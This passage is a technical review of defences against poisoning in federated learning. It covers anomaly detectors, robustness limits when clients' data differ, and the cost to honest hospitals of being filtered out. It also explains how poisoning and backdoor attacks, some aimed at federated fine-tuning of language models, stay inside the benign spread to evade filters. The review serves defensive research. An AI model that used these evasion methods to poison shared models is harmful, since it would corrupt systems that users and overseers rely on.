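A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns the distribution of updates instead of relying on a fixed formula. Its encoder turns an update $x$ into a normal distribution over a short vector $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the update from a random draw of $z$. Training minimises

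$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt update and $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution. The second term penalises distributions that stray from a standard normal, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Updates unlike those in the training data should have large reconstruction errors.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) detector needs suitable training data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proposed an early one that needed clean data, in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*. Huang (2025) tries to do without clean data in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto. Huang notes that a VAE trained on both honest and malicious updates learns to reconstruct both, which narrows the gap between their reconstruction errors.

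Huang's defence therefore trains two VAEs. The first trains on all the updates, and the server keeps the half with the smallest errors as a presumably clean set. The second trains only on this half and uses a truncated normal distribution, which keeps every component of $z$ between −2.5 and 2.5 so that extreme updates have less influence. The server then flags any client whose error exceeds the clean set's mean error by more than two standard deviations.

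The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term in the second VAE's loss is infinite if the encoder's distribution allows values that the truncated distribution rules out. An ordinary normal distribution allows every value, so the code must either truncate the encoder's distribution as well or approximate this term.

Keeping half of the updates is safe only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious and malicious updates are harder to reconstruct than honest ones. As with HMP-GAE, the updates from a tight group of colluders may be the easiest to reconstruct, and the server would then put them in its clean set.

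The cut-off can also cause false alarms, because the lower half of the errors varies less than the errors of all honest clients. If nobody attacked and the errors followed a normal distribution, a cut-off computed from the lower half would flag 34% of honest clients. The second VAE changes the errors, so the real rate may be different, and Huang reports no detection results without an attack.

In the experiments, 100 clients, most of which had images of only two digits, trained a small network on MNIST. 10%, 20% or 30% of the clients were malicious and either reversed the sign of their updates or added random noise to them. When 30% of clients reversed signs, the defence caught 91% of the attackers, and the global model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% without a defence. The defence caught at least 95% of the clients that added noise.

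These attacks are easy to notice because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, while honest clients' weights almost certainly moved far less in about five training steps per round at a learning rate of 0.001. The only other detector tested was a single VAE, which also used a different threshold, so the comparison does not show how much the truncation contributes. The single VAE's F1 score of 0.764 is also impossible as defined, because F1 must lie between precision (0.899) and recall (0.826).

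### FLDetector and consistency over time

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own history. An honest client's gradient changes between rounds partly because the global model has moved, and the server can predict that change:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat{H}^t(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, treated as a gradient, and $\hat{H}^t$ estimates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the weights. The server estimates the Hessian's effect from recent changes in the global model and in the combined updates, and uses the same estimate for every client.

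A client's suspicion score is its average prediction error over recent rounds. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups and flags the one with the larger errors. Otherwise it flags nobody, whereas BayBFed's cut-off always flags at least one client. HMP-GAE also compares a client with its past, using a drift value, but it does not predict how an honest client should change.

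A model with a single weight $w$ shows what this can detect. Suppose honest client $i$ has the loss $\frac12(w-a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the value its data favour. Its gradient is $w-a_i$, and the Hessian is 1. When the global weight moves from 0 to 1:

- A client with $a_i=3$ sends −3 and then −2, exactly as predicted.
- A client with $a_i=10$ sends −10 and then −9. Its data are unusual, but its error is also zero.
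- An attacker with $a_i=3$ who reverses the sign sends 3 and then 2. The server predicts 4, so the error is 2.
- An honest client with three times the curvature, whose gradient is $3(w-3)$, sends −9 and then −6. The server predicts −8, so this error is also 2.

A test of consistency over time thus tolerates clients whose data favour different models, but not clients whose loss functions have different curvature. The proof that FLDetector gives honest clients lower expected scores than malicious ones assumes that data are IID and that attackers reverse the sign of their updates.

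The method can also miss data poisoning. A client that trains normally on mislabelled data might favour $a_i=-3$. It would send 3 and then 4, exactly as predicted. If the client has poisoned its data from the start, its past updates still predict its next one well.

FLDetector is designed to remove most malicious clients and leave the rest to a robust averaging method. It needs a recent update from every client. In its experiments, all clients took part in every round, and detection began only at round 50. Even under these conditions, detection was weaker on CIFAR-10. If a server instead draws ten of 200 clients per round, as in the G²uardFL experiments, a client's previous update is on average 20 rounds old.

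*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that FLDetector could not identify malicious clients accurately in many cases, and attributed this to differences between clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to lower overall accuracy. Both papers propose competing methods, which gave the researchers a reason to look for settings where FLDetector fails. Still, the first paper's explanation fits the one-weight example, where an honest client with a different loss curve looks just like an attacker.

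## Whether the assumed structure survives when clients' data differ

Suppose a share $d$ of the clients, less than half, sends the number $a$, and the rest send 0. If everyone is honest and the minority has unusual data, the right average is $da$. If the minority is malicious, the right answer is 0, the average of the honest clients. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same output. The two right answers are $da$ apart, so that output is wrong by at least $da/2$ in one of the cases.

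This limits every defence that has only the updates to go on, and the limit grows with the differences between honest clients. In the honest world the updates have a variance of $z=d(1-d)a^2$, so the squared error in the worse of the two worlds is at least

$$\left(\frac{da}{2}\right)^2=\frac{dz}{4(1-d)}$$

With $d=0.2$ and $a=1$, the error is at least 0.1, which is half the correct average of 0.2 in the honest world. Only an output of exactly 0.1 keeps the error this low in both worlds. Krum would output 0, which is correct if the minority are attackers but excludes them if they are honest. A plain average would output 0.2, which is correct for an honest minority but gives attackers their full influence.

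*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves the same limit for a whole training run. In its construction, the majority's and minority's data favour different models. Malicious clients compute their gradients in every round as if they had the minority's data, so more rounds give the server no new information. If $\zeta^2$ is the largest variance that honest gradients may have, the final model's squared gradient is at least $d\zeta^2/4$ in one of the worlds, however long training lasts.

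A similar argument gives a lower limit on $\kappa$, the coefficient that multiplies the honest updates' spread in the guarantee for Krum described earlier. Let $f$ of $n$ clients send $a$ and the rest send 0. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, their updates have no spread, so a rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return exactly 0. But the honest clients may instead be the $f$ that sent $a$ and $n-2f$ of those that sent 0. The output then differs from the honest average by $af/(n-f)$. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the honest updates gives the limit that *Fixing by Mixing* states for every rule, $\kappa\ge f/(n-2f)$. With 100 clients, this limit is 0.33 for 20 attackers and 2 for 40.

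Heterogeneity can also reduce the share of malicious clients that even the best possible rule can tolerate, so a benign majority may not be enough. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) allows the spread of honest gradients to grow with the length of their mean, up to $G^2+B^2\|\text{mean gradient}\|^2$. Under this assumption, the tolerable share falls from one half to $1/(2+B^2)$, which is a third for $B=1$ and a sixth for $B=2$.

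These limits assume that the number of attackers is known. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies a server configured for $\hat f$ attackers when there are $f$. If $\hat f$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it is too high, $\kappa$ must be at least $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. With 100 honest clients, $\kappa$ is therefore at least 0.43 if the server is configured for 30 attackers, compared with 0.11 if it is configured for ten. Overestimating the number of attackers thus increases the error, and the increase is larger when honest clients differ more.

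### Information from outside the updates

Trusted data can distinguish the two cases, because the server can test whether the minority's update improves the model on examples known to be correct. The dataset can be small. *BOBA* (2022), a defence for clients with uneven class shares, gave the server 20 examples per class in its MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. It also tested a model trained only on the server's data, to check that so few examples could not replace the clients. Coverage matters more than size. If the server has no examples of a rare disease, an update from hospitals that treat it will look useless whether or not it is honest.

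A client's history helps only if attackers change their behaviour, and the attackers in Karimireddy and colleagues' construction never do. The server can use it to detect a client that turns malicious partway through training, or one that departs from a baseline the server has some other reason to trust.

Knowing who the clients are can rule out some attacks. If three similar updates come from three registered hospitals, the hospitals are not Sybils, although an attacker may still have broken into all three. If it is safe to assume that no attacker controls more than one hospital, the server can keep all three updates, because at least two of them are honest.

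### Near the end of training

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a case in which the limit disappears, when $G=0$ and the spread of honest gradients is at most $B^2$ times the squared length of their mean. The mean is zero at the optimum, so every honest client's gradient is zero there too, and one model fits all of their data. They argue that this holds in most realistic settings because modern networks have so many parameters. Honest gradients then move closer together as training proceeds, which makes attackers easier to spot.

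Measured cosines between honest updates fit the assumption $V\le B^2S$ poorly. In the signal-plus-deviation model, this bound means that the expected cosine is at least $1/(1+B^2)$. Li, Lin and colleagues found average cosines slightly below zero after the first few rounds. Even a cosine of 0.05 would require $B^2=19$, and the breakdown formula would then allow less than 5% of clients to be malicious. The convergence proof of Karimireddy and colleagues has a stricter requirement, $B^2<1/(60cd)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. With 10% malicious clients ($d=0.1$) and $c=1$, $B^2$ must be below 0.17 and the cosine above 0.85.

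Real updates also contain batch noise and the effects of several local steps, so the true $B$ may be smaller than these cosines imply. Allowing $G>0$ also permits a smaller $B$, but it brings back the error that no amount of training removes.

Honest updates can also shrink towards zero without pointing the same way. The distances between them then become small while their cosine similarities stay near zero, so a filter that relies on honest clients agreeing in direction has no agreement to detect. A filter that flags excessive agreement may work better than before, because colluding clients still share a goal.

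### FedGraph and ProDiGy on uneven data

Uneven data makes honest clients' models differ more. This should make attackers harder to find for defences that assume benign models resemble one another, but easier to find for defences that look for models that agree too much. Chen and colleagues designed FedGraph on the second assumption and tested it with different Dirichlet parameters. The table gives averages over five triggers, in per cent.

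| | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=10$ | $\alpha=100$ | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 85.25 | 93.55 | 98.25 | 98.25 | 91.75 |
| False alarm rate | 5.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| Attack success, FedGraph | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 2.42 |
| Attack success, plain averaging | 55.85 | 61.82 | 67.72 | 72.92 | 66.15 |

FedGraph's detection was worst on the most uneven data, where the assumption implies it should be best. Most of the drop came from the backdoor that the year 2024 activates. At $\alpha=0.1$, FedGraph caught only 56.25% of the clients that planted this backdoor and flagged 15% of the honest ones.

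FedGraph's cut-off of 0.8 for linking two clients could explain the dips at both ends. In the simple model, the cosine between colluders exceeds this cut-off when $S+A>4V$. Malicious clients also have data of their own, and here half of each one's training data was clean. As the data become more uneven, $V$ therefore grows for attackers too, until they lose their links and look like the scattered honest clients. When the data are very similar and the backdoor is weak, so that $V$ is negligible and $A$ is less than about 0.56 times $S$, attackers and honest clients are all linked to one another, and again nobody stands out. Dips at both ends would, however, contradict the idea that more varied honest clients always help FedGraph.

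The drop in detection on IID data may still be chance. Detection of one multi-trigger attack fell from 95% at $\alpha=100$ to 76.25% on IID data, even though a split with $\alpha=100$ is almost IID. Nearly all the reported detection rates are multiples of 1/80, as a single run with 20 rounds and four attackers would produce. The drop would then amount to 15 decisions, and because colluders tend to share a fingerprint and escape detection together, it could come from about four rounds in which they all escaped.

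Attackers that the defence missed did little damage in these tests. At $\alpha=0.1$, the 2024 backdoor never worked under FedGraph, whereas it worked 41% of the time under plain averaging. The attacks' average success under plain averaging was lowest at $\alpha=0.1$, although Chen and colleagues write that uneven data amplify the attacks. The 61.82% they quote for that setting is the figure for $\alpha=0.5$.

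Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.1$, again with three malicious clients out of ten. The table gives accuracy in per cent for clients that took ten local steps without momentum. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and centred clipping limits how far any update can move the result from the previous one. Both used nearest-neighbour mixing, described below.

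| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | ProDiGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| A little is enough | 14.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 | 66.1 |
| Fall of Empires, small | 68.2 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 68.3 |
| Fall of Empires, large | 10.0 | 69.4 | 47.9 | 68.1 |
| Label flipping | 58.8 | 58.0 | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| Sign flipping | 10.0 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 61.5 |

ProDiGy never fell below 61%, while every other rule fell below 24% under at least one attack. Its largest lead was against "A little is enough", in which the attackers send identical updates. ProDiGy gives those updates a score of zero, so this lead is weak evidence of how well it handles attackers who vary theirs.

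Sign flipping, where the malicious updates differ, is a better test. ProDiGy again did worse than the strengthened rules, and the gap widened in other settings. With momentum, its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 64.0% for plain averaging. Ergisi and colleagues inspected the distances in one round and found that one honest client was closer to a malicious client than to another honest client. They suggest that plain averaging did well because it favours no direction, while a filter sometimes removes honest clients and keeps attackers.

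Real differences between people did less damage than this artificial split. FEMNIST clients are individual writers, who differ more in style than in which characters they write. With 100 writers, 30 of them malicious, ProDiGy's accuracy stayed between 79.2% and 88.0% under all five attacks, while each of the other rules fell below 23% under at least one. ProDiGy again did worst under sign flipping, where plain averaging reached 87.3%.

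### Repairs and their costs

Robust rules can fail on uneven data even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of clients that hold either +1 or −1 in almost equal numbers. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1, because no single client represents the whole. In an experiment on MNIST with 20 honest clients, they made each class rarer than the one before and divided the data unevenly among the clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the parameter-by-parameter median 80.4%. The models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits, and their accuracy was still this high only because rare classes count for little in the total.

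The proposed repair, bucketing, randomly divides the updates into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to the robust rule. The averages are more alike than the individual updates, with variance lower by a factor of $s$. With groups of two, accuracy in the same experiment rose to 93.3% for Krum, 97.3% for the geometric median and 95.6% for the ordinary median.

The drawback of bucketing is that one malicious update contaminates its whole group, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of up to the group size $s$. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, random pairs leave about 18 contaminated groups out of 50 on average, and 20 at worst. Groups of three could leave 20 out of 34, which is a majority. The guarantee for Krum requires a malicious share below one quarter after bucketing, so it allows no bucketing when 20% of clients are malicious. Bucketing is even more limited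 in small federations. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that it is impossible with four hospitals, and that with six hospitals and one attacker it leaves only three groups.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids the randomness. It replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. The server has to know $f$ and compute the distance between every pair of updates. The paper proves that the combination is optimal up to constant factors. For a rule with coefficient $\kappa$, mixing guarantees a coefficient of $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$, where lower is better. With 100 clients and five attackers, this lowers Krum's guaranteed coefficient from 6.3 to 3.1, but with 20 attackers it raises it from 8 to 18. The guarantee improves only when fewer than about 10% of clients are malicious,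 although mixing may help more in practice.

The two-worlds argument still applies to both repairs. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1, with $f=2$. Mixing leaves the eight zeros unchanged and turns each 1 into 0.25, the average of two ones and six zeros, so the median is still 0. With random pairs, at most two of the five groups contain a 1, so the median is again 0. The two clients therefore have no effect on either result, even if they are honest.

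Other defences compare every update with a reference. In Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, the reference $x$ comes from clean data if there are any, and otherwise from an existing robust rule. The similarity of an update $y$ with $p$ parameters is

$$H(x,y)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{|x_i|}{|y_i-x_i|+|x_i|}$$

The similarity score is 1 for an exact match. To save computation, the server compares only short random segments of the vectors and adds a penalty that depends on the segment's length. It repeats this several times and keeps only the clients that score among the best every time.

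H+ can rank an honest client with rare data below an attacker. Suppose the reference is (1, 0.1) and an honest client's data mainly change the second parameter, so it sends (0, 1). Its similarity to the reference is 0.3. An attacker that sends the reversed reference, (−1, −0.1), has a similarity of 0.33, and the length penalties are almost the same. Without clean data, H+ also needs an honest majority and is affected by errors in the rule that supplies its reference. The server must choose the segment length, the number of repetitions, the number of clients to keep and two constants in the penalty.

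H+ did improve accuracy on uneven data. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of clients malicious and sending Gaussian noise, making the data more uneven reduced the median's best accuracy from 49.0% to 22.8%, but only from 55.1% to 54.2% when H+ was added. However, Gaussian noise is much easier to separate from honest updates than a malicious update that imitates a client with rare data.

A server can also return several models instead of one. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) clusters the clients and gives each cluster a model averaged from its own members. Nobody has to decide which cluster is malicious, so the method does not need a benign majority. In the two-worlds example, an honest minority would get a model for its own data, and attackers would get their own poisoned one. However, the honest minority would lose the benefit of everyone else's data. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge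 that an honest client can be placed in a malicious cluster and then receive the poisoned model.

### Honest clients that lose their influence

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that robust methods can filter out honest clients with rare data, particularly those from minority groups. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which analyses a robust form of FedAvg, says that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives and calls this a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

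Malkani measured which honest hospitals lose influence, using real medical data from four hospitals treating heart disease, six regions with breast cancer patients and six centres with skin images. The server's defences were set up to handle one attacker, although every client was honest. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates lay farthest from the rest. The hospital with the least influence was Switzerland in the heart data, with only 30 training patients, and the largest centre in the skin data, with 53% of the images. Under the median, Switzerland's influence was about half of an equal share.

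Filters that select whole updates could shut out a hospital. Multi-Krum, which kept updates from five of the six skin centres, gave one honest centre no influence. Accuracy at the worst-served centre fell from 43.8% under plain averaging to 36.8%, while overall accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 48.0%. On the breast cancer data, Krum ignored the American South and relied heavily on Canada, which had only 40 training patients. The model's C-index, the percentage of patient pairs it ranks correctly by survival, fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

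Reducing a hospital's influence doesn't always hurt accuracy. The median gave the Swiss hospital less influence, yet accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. When the median also weighted hospitals by their number of patients, the Swiss hospital lost all its influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a weighted average.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses, so tests have to measure results for individual clients. *FUSE* (2026) screens clients in a form of federated learning that gives extra weight to those for whom the model performs poorly. It reports accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients and checks whether screening keeps clients with high loss.

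Malkani's experiments also show how much performance is lost when a server wrongly excludes an honest hospital. He trained each model without one hospital, then compared it with a model trained on everyone's honest updates and with one trained while that hospital attacked. The table applies his results to a server that uses plain averaging and must decide whether to exclude a suspected hospital. Losses and gains are in points of accuracy or C-index. The last column, calculated from them, gives the probability that the hospital is malicious above which excluding it improves the expected result.

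| Suspect | Cost if honest | Gain if malicious | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart) | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| Hungary (heart) | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| US Northeast (breast cancer) | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| Largest centre (skin) | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |

A server should therefore be much surer before excluding Hungary than before excluding the Northeast, but none of the defences above takes this into account. Exclusion can lower accuracy for the excluded hospital's own patients far more than it lowers the average. Leaving the federation lowered accuracy on Hungary's own patients by up to 34.4 points, depending on the aggregation rule, and on one skin centre's by up to 42.0 points. These are large hospitals in small federations with simple models, so excluding a single phone among thousands would matter much less. The gains from exclusion were also measured under attacks that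 lower general accuracy. A backdoor may leave accuracy unchanged, but its harm could justify excluding a client on much weaker suspicion.

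## Whether attackers can imitate benign models

An attacker that knows how the server compares updates can often make its own updates look benign by that measure. Published attacks have matched benign clients' distances to the global model and their cosine similarities to one another. There is much less evidence that these attacks defeat real defences, because most of the tests compared distances or similarities without running a defence. An attacker whose updates stay close to benign ones can also change the global model only a little in each round.

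### Staying within the benign spread

A defence that removes outliers must set a limit on how far a benign update may lie from the rest. When clients' data differ, that limit has to be loose, and malicious updates can deviate as far as it allows. "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attacker that submits the average benign update, shifted by less than benign updates vary among themselves. The attacker can estimate the average and the variation by observing other clients' updates, or by training honestly on the data of the clients it controls, if those data resemble everyone else's.

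Such an update can look more typical than any benign one. In the simple model from the first section, nearly all benign updates lie at a distance of about $\sqrt V$ from their average, and none lie near it. A malicious update at half that distance from the average has a squared distance of about $1.25V$ to a benign update, compared with about $2V$ between two benign updates. Krum therefore ranks the malicious update above the benign ones.

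The same closeness exposes the attack to a server that also checks for updates that are too typical. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that malicious updates were markedly closer to the aggregated update than benign ones were, and markedly more similar to other clients' updates throughout training. A two-sided cut-off like GShield's could catch such updates, provided that its baseline is still accurate.

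The damage varies widely. The attack nearly ruined plain averaging in Ergisi and colleagues' tests on uneven CIFAR-10 data. *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also used plain averaging and uneven data, with two malicious clients out of seven, but its clients fine-tuned language models to sort news by topic. Accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 89.5% with DistilBERT and from 89.4% to 86.8% with Pythia. The network and the task differed between the two studies, and the size of the shift may have too, so it is unclear why the language models were damaged less.

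Backdoored updates can also stay within the normal variation among benign updates, as the constrain-and-scale attack tries to do. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, describe a backdoor that changes only the small share of weights that matter least for the ordinary task and does not enlarge the update. They point out that enlarged updates are easy to clip or detect and can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Their attacker chooses which weights to change based on the defence it expects, so keeping the defence secret gives some protection.

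A server can respond by filtering more strictly, but this lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. In Fang and Chen's attack-free runs on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for DeepSight and 61.0% for Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with trimming.

### Colluders that vary their updates

FoolsGold, FedGraph and ProDiGy all rely on similarity among attackers' updates, which colluders can reduce by varying what they send. To do this, the colluders need to know how similar benign clients' updates usually are, but they don't need to see anyone else's update in the current round.

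In the tests described earlier, variation among the malicious models defeated FLAME's filter and weakened ProDiGy. FedGraph's tests provide little evidence on this problem because the attackers shared a goal and did not try to hide it. When Chen and colleagues raised the cosine needed to link two clients from 0.8 to 0.9, average detection barely changed, from 95.5% to 96.0%, which suggests that most colluding pairs had cosines above 0.9.

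Colluders who do hide it lose some of their influence. Suppose that $f$ colluders among $n$ clients match benign clients in the length of their updates and in every pairwise cosine, both with one another and with benign clients. In the simple model, each of their updates must then contain the shared signal $s$ plus a deviation of squared length $V$, at right angles to everyone else's deviation. Deviations at right angles add up slowly, so together the colluders can displace the average by only

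$$\frac{\sqrt{fV}}{n}$$

With 20 colluders among 100 clients, this displacement is $0.045\sqrt V$, about half the displacement that the 80 benign clients cause through their own differences. If the colluders all sent the same deviation, they could displace the average by $0.2\sqrt V$, so checking every pair would cut their largest displacement by more than three quarters.

A real server could not enforce this so exactly. Cosines vary between benign pairs, as the example of the three similar hospitals showed, and any tolerance for that variation also helps colluders. Colluders can also push in the same direction every round, whereas the batch noise in a benign deviation keeps changing.

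A record of past updates, such as FoolsGold keeps, can reveal such a steady push. If the colluders' updates share a component of squared length 0.25 and each colluder adds fresh noise of squared length 1 every round, the cosine between two colluders' updates is 0.20 in any one round but 0.83 when each colluder's updates are summed over 20 rounds. For benign clients with the same single-round cosine, the cosine after 20 rounds is only 0.32 if half of their deviation comes from their data and so persists across rounds. The record helps much less against colluders whose differences also persist, because they look like clients with different data.

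### The graph autoencoder attack of 2023

An attacker that matches the average and spread of benign models does not reproduce the relations among them. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that tries to reproduce these relations with a graph autoencoder, the kind of network that defences such as HMP-GAE use to find anomalies. The attacker eavesdrops on the models that benign clients upload and learns the graph of similarities among them. It then combines an altered version of the graph with features of the benign models to produce a model meant to raise the global model's training loss while staying within a set distance of the global model.

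The attacker therefore has to read other clients' models in each round before it sends its own. Li, Zheng and colleagues call the attack data-agnostic because it needs no training data, but they do not explain how an attacker without data can tell whether the training loss is rising.

The attack was tested on support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. The experiments had 5 to 25 benign clients and usually one attacker. Under attack, the global model's accuracy settled near 82% on MNIST, 81% on fashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 25% on CIFAR-10.

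The last figure is hard to compare with the 96% reported without an attack, because the paper does not tie that 96% to a particular dataset. A linear classifier typically gets only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images right when choosing among all ten classes, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with the attack. The number of classes in the task is also unclear, which matters because 25% accuracy would be well above chance with ten classes but far below it with two. The paper describes datasets with ten classes, but its printed loss function is for two, and its example of MNIST errors involves only the digits 0 and 6.

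The effect varied between clients. On fashionMNIST, accuracy fell by 37% for one client and 24% for another, while two others may have gained slightly. With two attackers, average accuracy rose as the number of benign clients grew from 5 to 25, as expected if the damage depends on each attacker's share of the average.

Li, Zheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that existing defences fail to detect the attack, but they did not run any defences in their experiments. They plotted each client's Euclidean distance to the global model and found that the malicious model was closer than the benign ones, which they took to mean that the server could not identify it. A filter that removes only distant models would keep it, but a test that also looks for unusually close models might flag it. Some of the same researchers later applied this stricter test to a rival attack, "A Little Is Enough".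 In their November 2025 paper, Cai and colleagues count its updates as outliers partly because some are markedly closer to the global update than benign ones are.

### The proof

Li, Zheng and colleagues also offer a proof that training under attack still converges, but to a worse model. The proof puts an upper limit on how far the global loss remains above its minimum, but two of its steps in the preprint are wrong.

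The first misstates Jensen's inequality as $\mathbb{E}(x^2)\le(\mathbb{E}x)^2$. The correct inequality is $\mathbb{E}(x^2)\ge(\mathbb{E}x)^2$, and the difference between the two sides is the variance. For example, if a gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of its square is 1, but the square of its average is 0. The proof therefore leaves out the harm that variation in the gradients does to training.

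The second error concerns the progress made in each round. The proof derives an upper bound $U$ on the length of the attacked model's gradient, $\|\nabla F\|\le U$, and then uses

$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F\|^2\le-\frac{\eta}{2}U^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The minus sign reverses the inequality. If the gradient's length is 1 and the bound is 3, the left side is $-\eta/2$ and the right side is $-9\eta/2$, which is smaller. An upper bound on the gradient cannot guarantee that the loss falls by at least a certain amount.

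Both errors make training under attack look more successful than the argument justifies, so the stated limit does not follow. The theorem's formula is also inconsistent with the summary below it. As the number of rounds grows, the formula approaches $(D_a/D)F^{\max}$, where $D_a$ is the amount of data the attacker claims, $D$ is the total, and $F^{\max}$ is the malicious model's largest possible loss. The summary gives the limit as $2D_aL_cd_T/(D-D_a)$, where $L_c$ bounds how fast the loss can change and $d_T$ is the permitted distance from the global model.

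Even a corrected proof would not show that the attack works, because it would only put an upper limit on the remaining loss, and the damage could still be zero.

### Later versions of the attack

*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the graph autoencoder with a variational one, which learns a probability distribution for each node. Its graph links the model's parameters instead of the clients, so the attacker can learn which parameters vary together. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, July 2025) applied the attack to language models. The November 2025 and 2026 papers developed it further. Only the July 2025 paper reports a test against a working defence.

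| Version | Benign clients | Malicious clients | Defence run | Malicious updates compared with benign ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5–25 | usually 1 | none | closer to the global model |
| 2024 | 3–30 | 1–5 | none | closer to the global model |
| July 2025 | 4 | 2 | cosine threshold | above the threshold |
| November 2025 | 5 | 2 | none | similar distances and cosines |
| 2026 | 5 | 2 | none | similar distances and cosines |

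The 2024 version again attacked support vector machines and did modest damage. In one test, Li, Yuan and colleagues raised the number of attackers from one to five, against only three benign clients, and average accuracy fell by about 5% on MNIST, 12% on fashionMNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. The global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 58%, compared with 25% in the 2023 paper. Li, Yuan and colleagues say the loss was limited because a large one could reveal the attacker. They also write that defences based on probabilistic graph models can detect earlier attacks, but they do not test their own attack against one.

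In the July 2025 test, clients fine-tuned DistilBERT for 20 rounds to classify news articles. Two attackers tried to make the model label business articles containing financial keywords as sports. Their success rate stayed below 2% at first and later rose to 60%, while overall accuracy remained around 83%. The server removed clients whose cosine similarity fell below a threshold that it adjusted over time, but both attackers stayed above the threshold in every round. This is evidence against one simple filter, but the test did not cover a server that also looks for excessive similarity. Without an attacker-free run for comparison, we also can't tell whether the attack reduced overall accuracy.

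The two most recent versions did much more damage. In the November 2025 tests, average accuracy with DistilBERT fell from about 92% to 81.7%, and with Pythia it varied between 25% and 70%. In the 2026 tests on AG News, the attack lowered accuracy by about 10% with DistilBERT, 26% with Pythia and 5.8% with the larger Qwen2.5. The malicious updates' distances and cosine similarities closely matched those of benign clients, which removes the obvious weakness of the 2023 version. But in the 2026 paper, Cai, Li and colleagues assume that all clients, including the attacker, know the server's detection thresholds.

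The graph's contribution to the attack's success is less clear. The attacker measures how two parameters vary together by comparing their values across the updates it has overheard. With five benign clients, each comparison uses at most five pairs of numbers, and the cosine between two random sets of five numbers typically has a magnitude of around 0.45. Much of the structure the autoencoder learns could therefore be due to chance.

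Cai, Li and colleagues tested a version of the attack without the graph, which built its updates from the benign average. It did about 12% less damage with DistilBERT and 20% less with Pythia. However, its updates were about 60% closer to the global update than benign ones were. That closeness alone would limit the damage, so the comparison does not show how much the graph contributed.

The 2026 results also give only mixed support to the argument that larger models make attacks easier to hide. On Yahoo! Answers, training all of DistilBERT's parameters instead of a small LoRA module lowered accuracy under attack from 63.3% to 52.6%. With Qwen2.5, a larger LoRA module raised accuracy under attack from 53.9% to 60.2%. The paper gives no attack-free accuracy for the larger settings, so the gain may come from better learning rather than greater resistance to the attack.

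It is not known whether a graph-based defence can detect these attacks. FedCut predates them, and none of the five backdoors in FedGraph's tests used a graph autoencoder. Some of the researchers behind these attacks also developed HMP-GAE, and they tested it with the same datasets, number of rounds and mix of clients as the 2026 attack. But Li, Cai and colleagues do not name the attack they simulated in those tests, so their results cannot count as a test against any particular version.

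### Encryption, history and behaviour

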